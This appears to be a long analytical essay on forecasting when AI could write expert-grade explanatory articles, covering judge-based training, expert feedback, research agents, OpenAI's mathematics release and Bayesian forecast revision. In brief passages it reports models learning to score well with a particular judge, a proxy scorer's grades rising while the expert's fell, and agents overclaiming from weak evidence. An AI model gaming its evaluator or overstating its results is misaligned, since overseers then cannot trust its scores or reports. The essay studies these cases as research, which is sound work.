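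| Trained model compared with | Gemini 3 Flash prefers the trained model | Human raters prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 87% | 67.5% |
| A model three times larger | 68% | 51% |

The gap is what we would expect if the model partly learned to score well with this particular judge. It may also come partly from the tests using different prompts and from the human study counting a tie as half a win, which pulls its figures towards 50%. Even after the penalty for overwrought prose, the human raters complained about heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details.

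The gains were smaller outside storytelling, which is more worrying for articles. Rajendhran and colleagues found the trained model weaker on biographies and book reviews, which depend more on evaluation than on narrative. A company would probably need to train directly on explanatory writing, with a rubric designed for it.

### Training on experts' preferences

Another approach is to train the scorer on experts' choices instead of written criteria. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 4,000 pairs of stories in which professional screenwriters had picked the better one. A conventional scorer, which outputs only a number, matched the screenwriters' choices on 54.1% of a separate set of 500 pairs. A scorer that writes out its reasons before scoring matched them on 68.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60%.

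The difference is larger than it sounds. If a scorer's errors are random, the number of comparisons needed to find the better of two texts with a given confidence falls roughly with the square of the scorer's distance from 50%. The conventional scorer would need about

$$\left(\frac{68.3 - 50}{54.1 - 50}\right)^2 \approx 20$$

times as many comparisons as the one that reasons.

Li and colleagues then used their scorer to train a larger model, which had already been trained on a great deal of fiction, to continue stories from an outline. On 300 prompts, human judges preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time, preferred Gemini's 25.4% of the time and called the rest a tie. The model also won 62.7% of comparisons with a version trained the same way using the conventional scorer. A scorer that is wrong nearly a third of the time was therefore good enough to improve the writing,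 and a better scorer improved it more. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the models of late 2026 would be harder to beat.

An expert's judgment is more useful than a scorer's, but experts can't read every draft. Ye and Benton tested how few drafts an expert would need to read. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. Training on Opus's grades raised the stories' average grade by 39 points but took roughly 150,000 graded stories. When a copy of the small model did the grading instead, the grades it gave soon rose while Opus's fell, and training achieved only 8% of the possible gain.

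The remedy was to pause training every few hundred steps and retrain the small scorer on fresh feedback from the expert on the latest stories. This recovered about 80% of the gain with a twentieth of the expert's grades, or about 7,500 stories. Scorers that learned from the expert's written comments held up much better than those that learned only from its numerical grades. Ho's forty comments on one draft are this kind of written feedback.

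If a human expert needed three hours to check and comment on a full article, doing this for 7,500 articles would take 22,500 hours and cost $2.25 million at $100 an hour. Even 150,000 articles would cost only $45 million, which is small beside a $25 billion wage bill. These estimates extrapolate from a result for a very small model writing stories, so they may be far off. But they suggest that a company would have more trouble finding enough good editors who agree with each other than paying for their feedback.

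A bigger weakness of the experiment is that Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. Ye and Benton showed that a small model can learn Opus 4.1's preferences, which aren't the same as an editor's. The same method also taught Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 1,000-word plans for research experiments. Plans are closer to articles, but the judge was again another Claude model.

Companies also have to decide whose preferences to use. Lambert argues in Interconnects that they train for the average user, who wants information quickly, and that averaging over many people removes the quirks of a writer's voice. Companies often pay the people who produce training data by the answer, which gives those people a reason to rush complex ones. Fine-tuning on a single author's books avoids the averaging. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that expert judges preferred human writing before this fine-tuning, but preferred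 the AI's writing 62% of the time after it. Training on examples alone doesn't always work, though. When Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on the anthology stories without any scoring, the quality collapsed and the stories ran far too long.

### An editor's 30,000 edits

The small media company Every has found a cheaper source of expert judgment in its own archive. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, describes the project in Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*. Every collected 30,000 edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee, and used them to write a prompt for a copy-editing agent. It ran the agent on the documents Lee had edited, compared the agent's edits with hers, and revised the prompt to bring them closer. Staff can now ask the agent to edit a document, and when Lee makes further changes, the agent adds them to its record of what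 it missed.

This gives Every a large set of examples with an expert's answer attached, which AI companies lack for writing. Ho argued that companies can't easily improve writing step by step against a score, which he called "hill-climbing". Shipper uses the same word to describe what Every did with Lee's edits.

Copy editing is an easier target than writing, because each edit is small and many follow house rules. Shipper still calls the agent "not perfect" and says copy editing isn't fully automatable after years of trying. A record of edits also can't show whether an article needed a different structure or shouldn't have been written. Every's method changes only the prompt, not the model, which may limit how much it can improve. Ye and Benton similarly rewrote a prompt in response to the expert's feedback. They found no improvement in the stories and a quarter of the possible gain in the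 research plans. Shipper's company also sells an AI writing tool, so he has a reason to describe the project favourably.

But many publishers have archives like Lee's, and an AI company could license several of them to train a scorer. A scorer trained on one editor's edits would learn that editor's taste, which helps if the goal is an article for that editor's outlet.

### How fast writing could improve

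If companies haven't tried hard to train models to write well, AI writing could improve suddenly when one of them does. Lambert expects that someone will eventually build a model just for writing. He thinks this would mean rebuilding the later stages of training but wouldn't be "unfathomably expensive". Writers who retest each new model might see little change for a year or two and then a jump. Lambert doesn't expect such a model to come close to the best human writers within a few years, but a sound newsletter article doesn't require writing that good.

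If companies are trying but are limited by the scores, progress should be slower and steadier. Lambert has moved towards this view. In *I wrote an AI textbook* (Interconnects, 2026), he says he doesn't think companies have simply ignored writing, which is hard and lacks good training data. He had expected far more progress on non-fiction by now, and he attributes the much faster gains in code and mathematics to training on checkable answers. He expects people to do much of the work on the best textbooks for another two to five years (until 2028 to 2031). A textbook is much harder to write than an article, so this is compatible with Ho's median of around the start of 2029.

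The two explanations also reinforce each other. A team working on code can run tests and know within days whether a change helped, while a team working on prose may spend months without finding out. Code therefore gives a better return on the same effort, even before counting the larger wage bill for coding, and a manager with limited staff will choose it more often. Better scorers would make work on prose more productive and give companies more reason to do it. A forecaster who lowers the probability once because writing pays badly and again because it is hard to measure counts part of the same obstacle twice.

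The weak scores affect some parts of an article more than others. A program or a second model can often check a figure in a draft against the data it came from, so developers can train for accuracy much as they train for code. Free Press Journal reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra's error rate at its lowest reasoning setting was 16.7% on an internal test of factual errors, down from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Ho wanted to start again mainly because Claude's draft had many small errors, some of them factual. The factual ones should disappear sooner than the stilted prose, which nobody can yet score reliably.

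## Is the obstacle the prose or having something to say?

Better training might remove the factual errors from AI drafts, and later the stiff prose, and still leave articles that nobody wants to read because they lack a point worth making. The forecast depends partly on whether models can find one, because developers know how to improve some parts of an article much better than others.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or 2027, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that such a system could write extremely good novels. A system like that could certainly write a good blog post, which amateurs do every day without making a great discovery. Yet almost nobody then chose to read posts by language models. Even on a forum where many members expected powerful AI soon, moderators usually removed such posts. People used models for particular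 facts or judgements and rarely read the text for its own sake.

It was also unclear which planned advance would change this. Models had already trained on more than enough blog posts. Longer reasoning might help, but practising on mathematics and coding puzzles doesn't obviously teach a model to notice something interesting. The personality that companies give their chatbots might be at fault, but nobody seemed to be working on a different one. Automated AI researchers might solve the problem, but they would have to be brilliant at research while still failing at blogging, a much easier task.

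### Why people might not read AI posts

One explanation is that a good post starts with finding something out. Describing an odd rock takes little reasoning, but the description can be worth reading because the writer went out and looked at the rock. A chatbot answering a prompt hasn't looked at anything, but an AI agent could explore the internet, a dataset or a branch of mathematics. On this view, good AI posts won't appear until agents can do research unsupervised. A more speculative version is that good posts are a by-product of learning. Someone who has just changed their mind remembers what confused them, whereas a model has no such record of its training.

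Other people reject the premise because they read chatbots' answers all day and sometimes prefer them to a person's summary. If they are typical, AI has already taken over posts that explain something well known, and a "good post" now means one that a chatbot can't easily supply. Fixing the comparison to human posts of 2020 is meant to keep the standard from shifting in this way.

Some readers also stop as soon as a text looks machine-written. That doesn't explain Ho's result, because he read Claude's draft closely and rejected it for its faults.

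Ho's test is also evidence against the idea that models only lack something to say. Claude had a subject and a full set of survey results but still didn't work out what the results showed.

### The parts of an article

Writing an article involves at least six kinds of work, and Ho's test left four of them to Claude.

| Part | Who did it in Ho's test | What measures progress |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Ho | No repeated measure |
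| Gathering evidence | AI Digest | Scattered tests of research agents |
| Analysing data and drawing charts | Claude | Coding benchmarks and METR's time horizons |
| Getting the facts right | Claude | AI companies' own tests of factual errors |
| Explaining | Claude | No repeated measure |
| Style | Claude | Reader votes that compare models only with each other |

Ho writes in his Epoch AI post that data analysis, charts and missing context about his preferences held Claude back more than the writing did. He expects those problems to ease within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with his late median date. His main reasons for expecting slow progress apply to prose instead. The late date still makes sense if explanation and style become the obstacle once the charts are right, but his test couldn't show whether they will.

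AI also seems to be helping people write more accurately, at least in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them. He found an error that requires reworking a central claim in 5.95% of 656 preprints from before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of 137 from August and September. The second figure is just two papers, compared with about eight at the old rate. The two groups may also differ in other ways, but we would expect this fall if authors had started catching their mistakes with AI.

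### How the parts combine

Suppose a person chooses the question and an AI does the other five parts, each well enough 80% of the time. If success in one part tells us nothing about success in another, the chance that the whole article is good enough is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If the failures always coincide, the chance that a draft is good throughout is 80%. The chance would be zero if every draft failed in exactly one part, since five failure rates of 20% add up to 100%. That is very unlikely, because one problem, such as a confusing dataset, can spoil the analysis, the facts and the explanation of the same article.

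The difference between 33% and 80% matters a great deal for the date. To produce a usable article four times in five, the AI needs 80% on each part if the failures coincide, but 95.6% if they are independent. In the MIT FutureTech study, the log-odds of success at office tasks rose by 0.411 a year. At that pace, going from 80% to 95.6% takes

$$\frac{3.087 - 1.386}{0.411} \approx 4.1 \text{ years}$$

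Two forecasters who agreed on every measurement could therefore give dates four years apart because they disagreed about how failures combine. The pace comes from ratings of whole answers, so it is only a rough guide for parts.

Uneven progress makes the forecast even harder. If training raises data analysis and factual accuracy to 99% while the other three parts stay at 80%, the chance of a good article is 50%, assuming the parts fail independently. Perfecting data analysis and factual accuracy would add only another percentage point. Someone watching the coding benchmarks would see rapid progress, but the chance of a good article would stall at about 50%. Comments from an editor help more evenly. If they fix half the failures in every part, each part rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of a good article reaches 59%.

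Other work shows a similar drop when AI has to combine tasks. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, published days after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, describes a test called APEX. The latest models completed 64% to 78% of set tasks in law, medicine, consulting and finance. When agents had to switch between applications and complicated files by themselves, the best succeeded about 25% of the time. Multiplication roughly reproduces this result. At the four-field average of 68%, the chance of completing three independent steps is 31%, and the chance of completing four is 21%. But the most common failure was that models lost track of the task as they changed the files they were working on. This kind of mistake doesn't appear when a benchmark tests each part separately, so even the 33% could be too high.

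### Agents with a question and no answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could find something new to say. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas language models adopt, and the other was how a model for data in tables could detect that its data had changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 of model use and credit for renting processors. Researchers from the original teams graded the results as they would a conference submission.

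They scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty rented machines, and the only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran the agents themselves. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

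The agents also had sensible ideas at the start. Both human reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones when the results were weak, and moved on to duller ones. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

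The agent working on data in tables tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. One of the human reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Claude made a smaller version of the same mistake in Ho's test, where its explanation of the Cybench forecasts went beyond its evidence.

The reviewers also disliked the writing, giving it 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to make it more accessible. Nguyen couldn't quickly tell what was important from what was noise. The paper on personas had no charts in its main text, while the original had 15. Some of this may come from weak judgement, since an author who hasn't decided which result matters can't put it in the first paragraph.

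The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found a suitable real dataset. They couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

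A newsletter article is much easier to write than a conference paper, because explaining a survey doesn't require a new method. Agents that fail at the paper could still write the article. But both tasks require deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to support the point, and these agents were weakest at that.

### Important results that few people can read

Two months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which were strong where the agents' papers were weak. They cover 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took,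 on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

Some of the results are important. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that for a human, a proof related to the Riemann hypothesis would be "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

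The release also contained mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two papers that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are only 2.4% of the total, but few people had read the rest by then. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people have to check the others.

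Those readers often struggled. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae quotes one mathematician who dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, but also another who thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

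So in mathematics, by late 2026, a model could have a great deal to say and say it badly. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, so they aren't a fair test of how well the model could write. The company has promised better explanations in future releases. It also seems to recognize the need for them, since the Free Press Journal reports that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable.

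Even a computer-checked proof doesn't guarantee that the written explanation is sound. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone reading the paper to understand the solution would therefore have been studying an argument that no computer had checked.

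It's hard to generalise from theorems to articles because an open problem comes with readers who already want the answer. Mathematicians will work through bad prose to learn whether a famous conjecture is true, but newsletter readers won't do that to learn how a survey turned out. A newsletter author also has to choose a question that readers haven't heard of but will care about. The model may be able to do some of this. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

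Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objects in *Slopocalypse* that solving such problems is only a proxy for the new understanding that mathematicians really want. The objection is stronger for explanatory articles, because their only purpose is understanding.

An outlet could test whether analysis or writing is holding AI back by commissioning four versions of the same article. A person and an AI would each analyse the same unpublished data and write down their findings. Then a person and an AI would each write an article from each set of findings, and editors would judge all four without knowing who did what. Hanania's housing op-ed roughly matched the version with human ideas and AI prose, and his followers could barely distinguish it from his own. The paper on the zeta function is close to the version with AI findings and human editing, and mathematicians admired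 the result.

If editors accepted articles the AI wrote from a person's findings but rejected articles a person wrote from the AI's findings, the forecast should follow progress in research agents. If they accepted only the articles a person wrote, it should follow progress in training models to write. If they rejected both, the AI would have to improve at both research and writing, and the date would be later than progress in either one alone suggests.

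## How should the evidence be turned into a probability and revised?

A forecaster who can't tell whether research or prose will hold AI back can describe several scenarios, give each a weight, and combine the results. The running example does this for Ho's article as of 6 February 2026, using three invented scenarios.

### Three scenarios and their weights

In the fast scenario, companies are already training away most of the faults in Claude's draft, such as wrong figures and misplaced labels, and the median wait for a usable article is 1.5 years. In the middle scenario, explanation and style improve more slowly because nobody can score them well, and the median wait is 3 years. In the slow scenario, AI also has to learn which results matter to a reader, a skill few companies try to teach, and the median wait is 8 years.

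Each scenario has a constant hazard rate. If *m* is the median wait, the chance of success within *t* years is

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

| Scenario | Median wait | Weight | Chance by end of 2026 (0.9 years) | Chance by January 2029 (2.9 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.5 years | 30% | 34% | 74% |
| Middle | 3 years | 40% | 19% | 49% |
| Slow | 8 years | 30% | 8% | 22% |
| Mixture | | | 20% | 48% |

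The last row is the weighted average of the other three. For January 2029 it is 0.3 × 74% + 0.4 × 49% + 0.3 × 22%, or 48%, close to Ho's 50%. The result isn't very sensitive to the weights, since moving ten points of weight from the slow scenario to the fast one raises the 2029 figure by only five points.

The mixture also gives a 17% chance that the wait lasts beyond February 2036, and three-quarters of that comes from the slow scenario. Ho's two numbers alone are not enough to calculate such a figure.

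Other forecasters have built mixtures like this. Davidson gave 30% weight each to rules that count calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. A forecaster who gave 10% to AI never writing a usable article, and scaled down the other weights to match, would get a probability of 18% by the end of 2026 and 44% by January 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) combines forecasts of the Automated Coder based on METR's time horizons, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster picks their own weights.

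### After a failed draft

In Ho's test, a leading model failed even after forty comments. Unless someone else could get a far better draft out of the same model, a usable article had to wait for a new model, so the chance of success in the first few months after the test was close to zero. A constant hazard rate makes success as likely in the week after the test as in any later week, so the mixture's 20% for 2026 is too high.

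One way to correct it is to set the chance of success to zero for the first six months and then run each scenario as before. The mixture then gives 10% by the end of 2026 and 43% by January 2029. Lowering the 2026 figure to Ho's 5% requires keeping the chance at zero until mid-October, which lowers the 2029 figure to 40%. With this longer delay, accounting for the failed draft cuts the near-term figure by three-quarters but the longer-term figure by only about a sixth.

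Ho still gave 50% for 2029, so he must expect faster progress after 2026 than the mixture implies. He thinks better coding and models that keep learning after release will remove some of the obstacles. A forecaster who accepts his 5% but doubts this should end up nearer 40%.

### Learning from a quiet year

Suppose 2026 ends and no AI has written an article that Ho would use. If a forecast gave a chance *F*(*s*) of success by the end of 2026 and *F*(*T*) by January 2029, the revised chance for January 2029 is

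$$\frac{F(T) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

The top is the chance that the forecast had placed on 2027 and 2028. The bottom rescales it, because the forecaster now knows that nothing happened in 2026. For the original mixture and for Ho, this gives

$$\frac{0.483 - 0.200}{1 - 0.200} \approx 0.35, \qquad \frac{0.50 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.47$$

The mixture falls from 48% to 35%, and Ho's forecast only from 50% to 47%.

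Most of the mixture's fall comes from having less time left. With the old weights and two years to go, the chance would be 38%. The rest comes from a change in the weights, because a quiet year is more surprising in the fast scenario than in the slow one. To revise the weights, the forecaster multiplies each by the chance that its scenario gave to a quiet 2026:

| Scenario | Old weight | Chance of a quiet 2026 | Product | New weight |
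|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 66% | 0.198 | 24.7% |
| Middle | 40% | 81% | 0.325 | 40.6% |
| Slow | 30% | 92% | 0.277 | 34.7% |

The products add up to 0.800, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. Davidson revised his weights the same way, according to how surprising the failure to build AGI so far would be under each rule.

Ho's forecast barely moves because he had given 2026 only a 5% chance, so he expected a quiet year. The fall in the probability of success by a later date equals the odds of success in the quiet period multiplied by the chance of no success by that later date. That is 0.25 × 0.52, or 13 points, for the mixture and 0.053 × 0.5, or about 3 points, for Ho. The mixture's median moves from the end of February 2029 to May 2030, while Ho's moves by only a month or two.

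This doesn't make Ho's forecast better. If he is too optimistic about 2028, he will have almost no sign of it by the end of 2026. A second year without the event would be much stronger evidence. His probability for January 2029 would then fall to about 34% on the Weibull curve fitted to his numbers, and the mixture's would fall to 19%.

When the hazard rate is rising, a period without success can also lower the overall chance of success while raising the chance of success in the next period, which many people find odd. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk, spread equally over eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After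 seven, both are 33%. Similarly, in Ho's forecast, a quiet 2026 slightly lowers the chance for 2029 but raises the chance of success in the next twelve months from about 6% to between 20% and 27%, depending on the curve. In the mixture, both chances fall, with the twelve-month chance going from 22% to 20%.

A forecaster can spread these changes over 2026, lowering the mixture by a little over one point a month. Research on forecasters supports small, regular steps. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast political events on 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. The most accurate revised often and by small amounts. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time, whereas superforecasters made about five and moved by 11. People who kept re-entering the same number were slightly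 less accurate.

Copying the habit of making small, frequent revisions may not bring all of the benefit. Atanasov and colleagues found that small revisions were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good, while frequent revisions went with later improvement. They also gave a random half of the forecasters an hour of training in base rates and how to combine conflicting information. The trained group revised in smaller steps, more often, and was more accurate, the researchers explain in Scientific American. The typical question in the study was open for less than three months, but a question about articles would stay open for years.

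### Errors in weighing the reasons

Ho's two main reasons for slow progress, low pay and the difficulty of measurement, partly overlap. Suppose a forecaster starts at 48% and multiplies the odds by 0.6 for low pay, which gives 36%. Multiplying the odds by another 0.5 for the difficulty of measurement gives 22%. But a forecaster who has already allowed for low investment should count only what the measurement problem adds to it. If the second factor is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the probability is 31%.

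Reasons for confidence can overlap too. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo writes that his three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", which makes him somewhat more confident. However, he chose the inputs for all three, and all three use the same model and the same projections of computing power. According to a footnote, the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. By contrast, one of his colleagues thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for things that nobody had thought of.

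The same problem arises when combining several people's forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two people have each seen one flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. That is right if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, there have been two heads and the right answer is 3/4, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can produce. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that weighted averages always have this fault and that forecasters should push them further from the starting probability. But *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an earlier finding that simple averages do about as well as fancier methods, or better.

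Suppose two Epoch authors each start from the 22% that the elapsed-time rule gives for the end of 2026, try Ho's test on their own articles, and lower their forecasts to 10%. If their evidence is the same, the joint forecast is 10%. If it is entirely separate, each test multiplies the odds by 0.39, and the joint forecast is 4%. Both authors tested the same model, so the answer is probably closer to 10%. The scenario mixture needs no such correction because its weights are the probabilities that each scenario is true, so the weighted average is exact.

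Nobody has measured article writing repeatedly, so the ability could be improving even though some forecasters treat the missing trend as a reason to expect no progress. Markianos preferred the newer model in her blind comparison at Platformer, but she tested only one story. If Ho's hazard rate for 2026 held in every later year, the median would be 2038.

Others make the opposite mistake and assume that writing will improve as fast as coding. If AI could already succeed half the time at writing a publishable piece that takes an author two hours, a 20-hour article would be 3.3 doublings away. At METR's rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, AI would get there in late November 2026. It would get there in November 2027 at METR's rate since 2019, and in June 2029 at one doubling a year. The starting point is invented, but from any starting point the date depends largely on the assumed speed,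 so the forecaster needs an argument for that speed.

The best argument would separate the parts of an article, because making charts and checking figures have a lot in common with coding, but explaining a result to a newcomer doesn't. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how uneven progress can be within a single year. In January its author predicted AI's progress in five areas, and by August she thought mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while video and organising events were roughly on track. AI systems had perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, but she couldn't confirm that one had organised a child's birthday party. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

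In the same review, the standard for one of the harder predictions drifted. She had given about a 20% chance that AI would write from scratch a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In August she counted this as "beaten in spirit" because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, although several people had objected that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. Her reading is reasonable, since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. But the strict reading is the one that matters for forecasting writing, and she adds that the prediction might still fail it at the end of the year, given "how poor AI agents' writing still is".

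### A question that someone could settle

A vague forecast leaves plenty of room for this. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a chance of 10% or 90% depending on the context, and that forecasters in trouble can say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A question for the middle of Ho's forecast could read: *In December 2028, will an AI system write newsletter articles that editors would publish after light comments?* The organisers would fix these rules now:

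- The brief. Four outlets each supply an unpublished dataset and ask for an article of 1,500 to 2,000 words that explains it to their readers. Nobody outside the outlet sees the data before the test.
- The system. The organisers name one AI system that is on public sale, before they open the briefs. It gets the same prompt and tools for each brief.
- The comment budget. One person gives each draft two rounds of at most twenty comments, each no longer than two sentences, and may not write replacement text.
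- The judges. Five editors read the four AI articles mixed with four that experts wrote without AI, and don't know which are which.
- The standard. An article passes if at least three editors would publish it after no more than 90 minutes of their own editing, and two independent checkers find no error that changes a conclusion. The answer is yes if at least three of the four AI articles pass.
- The date. The organisers announce the result by 31 January 2029. If the test doesn't take place, or if more than one of the experts' articles fails, the question is void, because a standard that experts fail isn't expert-grade.

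If at least three of four articles must pass, an AI whose articles each have a 50% chance of passing would succeed 31% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would succeed 82% of the time. The limit to one system matters even more. If ten companies each entered a system whose articles pass half the time, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 98%.

This question is harder than Ho's because it requires three successes instead of one. But it may be easier in another way, because Ho judged the result himself and these judges may be less particular about Epoch's style. A forecaster should consider both differences before using his 50%.

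### Scoring the forecast

For Ho's original question about the end of 2026, his 5% and the mixture's 20% would get these Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecast | If no AI has succeeded | If one has |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, 5% | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.95² = 0.9025 |
| Mixture, 20% | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.80² = 0.64 |

Ho's forecast scores slightly better than the other if the event doesn't happen and much worse if it does. Its expected score is better if the true chance was below 12.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. A forecaster can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects a score of 0.16 if they say 20% and 0.18 if they say 5%, where lower is better.

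One result can't show who was right, since under both forecasts AI is likely to miss the milestone in 2026. The January 2029 question is even less useful for comparing the original forecasts, because 48% and 50% get almost the same score whatever happens. It is more useful for comparing the revised forecasts, 35% and 47%, because their scores will differ more.

To reward revision, the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied scored each day's standing forecast and averaged the results. Suppose no AI has succeeded by January 2029. Someone who left the mixture at 48% throughout would score 0.23, while someone who cut it to 35% at the start of 2027 and left it there would score 0.16. If an AI succeeded on the last day instead, the scores would be 0.27 and 0.37. The tournament also doubled its scores, so a constant 50% earned 0.5 instead of 0.25. Scores from different studies therefore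 aren't always comparable.

### What should move the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set triggers for reassessment in advance and tie them to observable events, such as AI completing a several-week software project by itself. The table lists suggested triggers for articles, each with a factor to multiply the odds by and the resulting probability for someone who starts at 48% for January 2029. **The factors are judgements with no data behind them**, and another forecaster could reasonably use 1.3 where the table has 1.5.

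| Observation | Factor | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same author repeats the test on a new model, needs half as many comments and finds no factual errors | 2 | 65% |
| Editors who don't know the source accept articles that AI wrote from a person's findings | 1.5 | 58% |
| A company trains a model on many editors' comments, and other editors prefer its articles to the old model's two times in three | 1.5 | 58% |
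| METR's software horizon grows faster than expected | 1.1 | 51% |
| AI drafts become accurate, but editors reject them for having no point | 0.8 | 43% |
| Two new flagship models in a row bring no fall in editing time | 0.6 | 36% |

Multiplying the first three factors would count linked reasons twice, because a company's training on editors' comments would probably cause the other two observations. Software horizons get a small factor because they bear on only part of the task. Growth at the expected pace gets no factor because the forecast already assumes it.

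Forecasters can account for some news by arithmetic instead of applying a factor. If companies released no new flagship models for a year, the forecaster could start every scenario a year later, which would lower the mixture to 36%. The AI Futures Project's August update avoids the need for this adjustment by forecasting what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. Someone forecasting articles should say whether they are predicting what will happen or what would happen at that pace.

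A forecaster can also write down what they expect to see on the way. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, and he now estimates that events are moving at about 75% of its pace. Ho could similarly describe the draft he expects at the end of each year, such as one with correct charts and figures but stiff prose at the end of 2026. If that draft came in April 2027 instead, progress would be running at 75% of the speed he had assumed. His wait would grow from 2.9 years to about 3.9, moving his median to December 2029. The quiet year alone would move it by only a month or two.
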